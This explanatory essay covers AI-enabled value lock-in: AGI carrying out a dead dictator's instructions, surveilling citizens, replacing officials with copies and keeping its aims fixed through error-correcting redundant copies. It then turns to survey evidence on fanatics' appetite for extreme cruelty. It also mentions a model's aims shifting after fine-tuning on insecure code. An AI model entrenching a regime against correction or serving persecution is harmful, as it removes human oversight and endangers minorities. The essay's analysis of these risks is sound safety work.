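Bad regimes have often ended or softened when a ruler died. In early 1953, the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders, and many Jews feared worse would follow. Stalin died on 5 March, and within a month his successors dropped the case. Lock-in means that such changes can no longer happen, so a regime or its values stay fixed.

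In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case that AI could bring this about. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years if the world's main powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

A dictator's heirs may disagree with him or fight one another, but an AI system doesn't age and could keep applying his instructions after his death. AI could also read everyone's messages and find a conspiracy when it was still only two people complaining to each other. The regime could replace any official who showed doubts with another copy of the system.

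The copies would also have to keep the same aims, and digital storage makes this easy because it allows a kind of error correction that written constitutions and human traditions lack. For example, a system of a trillion bits could be stored as 15 copies in separate places. Suppose one bit in a thousand flips at random in every copy each year, and a program then resets each bit to the value that most copies have. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least 8 of the 15 copies. The chance of this is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ per bit each year, so on average one wrong bit would appear about every 150 million years.

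But an unchanged file doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. A system has to keep learning to avoid becoming obsolete, and that means changing its own parameters. This can change its aims too, as happened when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The regime could keep an untouched original to judge each new version, but the original might not understand what a much more capable successor was doing. It might also have to apply a dead ruler's words to situations he never imagined, and two copies could interpret those words differently.

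Mistakes would also cause change. If every official and soldier is a copy of one AI system, they all share its flaws, and a single hack or misjudgement could bring down the regime. The uniformity that prevents drift would make such a failure worse.

The regime's foreign rivals could also overthrow it, as the Allies overthrew the Nazis. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this problem by assuming that most of the world's powers support the institution. In January 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would result in several powers instead of one, according to the essay on fanaticism. But the essay argues that a regime might survive alongside stronger neighbours if future technology favours defence, much as North Korea does now with its nuclear weapons.

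In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and he describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Claims about trillions of years deserve that caution. But a government can destroy a people within five years, so whether lock-in lasts fifty years or a trillion may not matter much to a persecuted minority.

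### Who would want extreme harm

What people would suffer under a lasting regime depends on what its rulers want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst outcomes would come from fanatics, who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and are willing to use any means. It counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These classifications are the essay's own, and its writers say they aren't historians.

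The essay includes a survey of 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two other statements were about building a system to cause "deserving people" unbearable pain forever. Participants also chose how long the most evil people should suffer, from "Not at all" to "Forever", and used a slider to show what share of humanity they thought deserved unbearable pain forever.

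The analysis kept 1,084 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave clearly contradictory percentages. It counted people who agreed with a statement (5 or more out of 7), chose "Forever", and said that at least 1% of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserved this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
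|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The differences between countries are weak evidence about national attitudes. Each country had only about 180 participants on average, so a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even in a random sample. The participants instead came from paid online panels, which differed between countries, and the translated questions may not have meant quite the same thing. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the checks. Of those included in the analysis, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserved it. Many people evidently agreed with the statement without holding a consistent view.

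Some respondents may have agreed only to show that they disapproved of evil. The question was also about evil people, and someone who wants murderers to suffer forever may not want to harm an ethnic group. Agreement with the hell statement correlated modestly with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several items meant to measure fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The results were similar under stricter and looser checks, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of them. The results suggest that a substantial minority will endorse extreme cruelty on a questionnaire, but they don't show how many would carry it out.

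At present, someone who wants to persecute a group usually can't, because they would need thousands of others to help. According to the essay, powerful enough AI could make acting on such a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. AI could also remove some of the handicaps that have made fanatics lose. Fanatics struggle to build coalitions, and they drive away talented people, as the Nazis drove out Jewish physicists, but these problems matter less to a ruler who can replace people with machines. Fanatics still start from a weak position. The essay lists three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together produce about 0.5% of the world's output.

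Mass killing doesn't require fanaticism either. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that people who consider themselves reasonable can also support atrocities. The reader cited Indonesia, where between 500,000 and a million people died in 1965–66 in killings that Western governments encouraged and supported with intelligence. The essay attributes the deaths in King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed. Screening leaders for fanaticism would therefore miss some of the people who might use an automated army against a minority, including those who only want its land.
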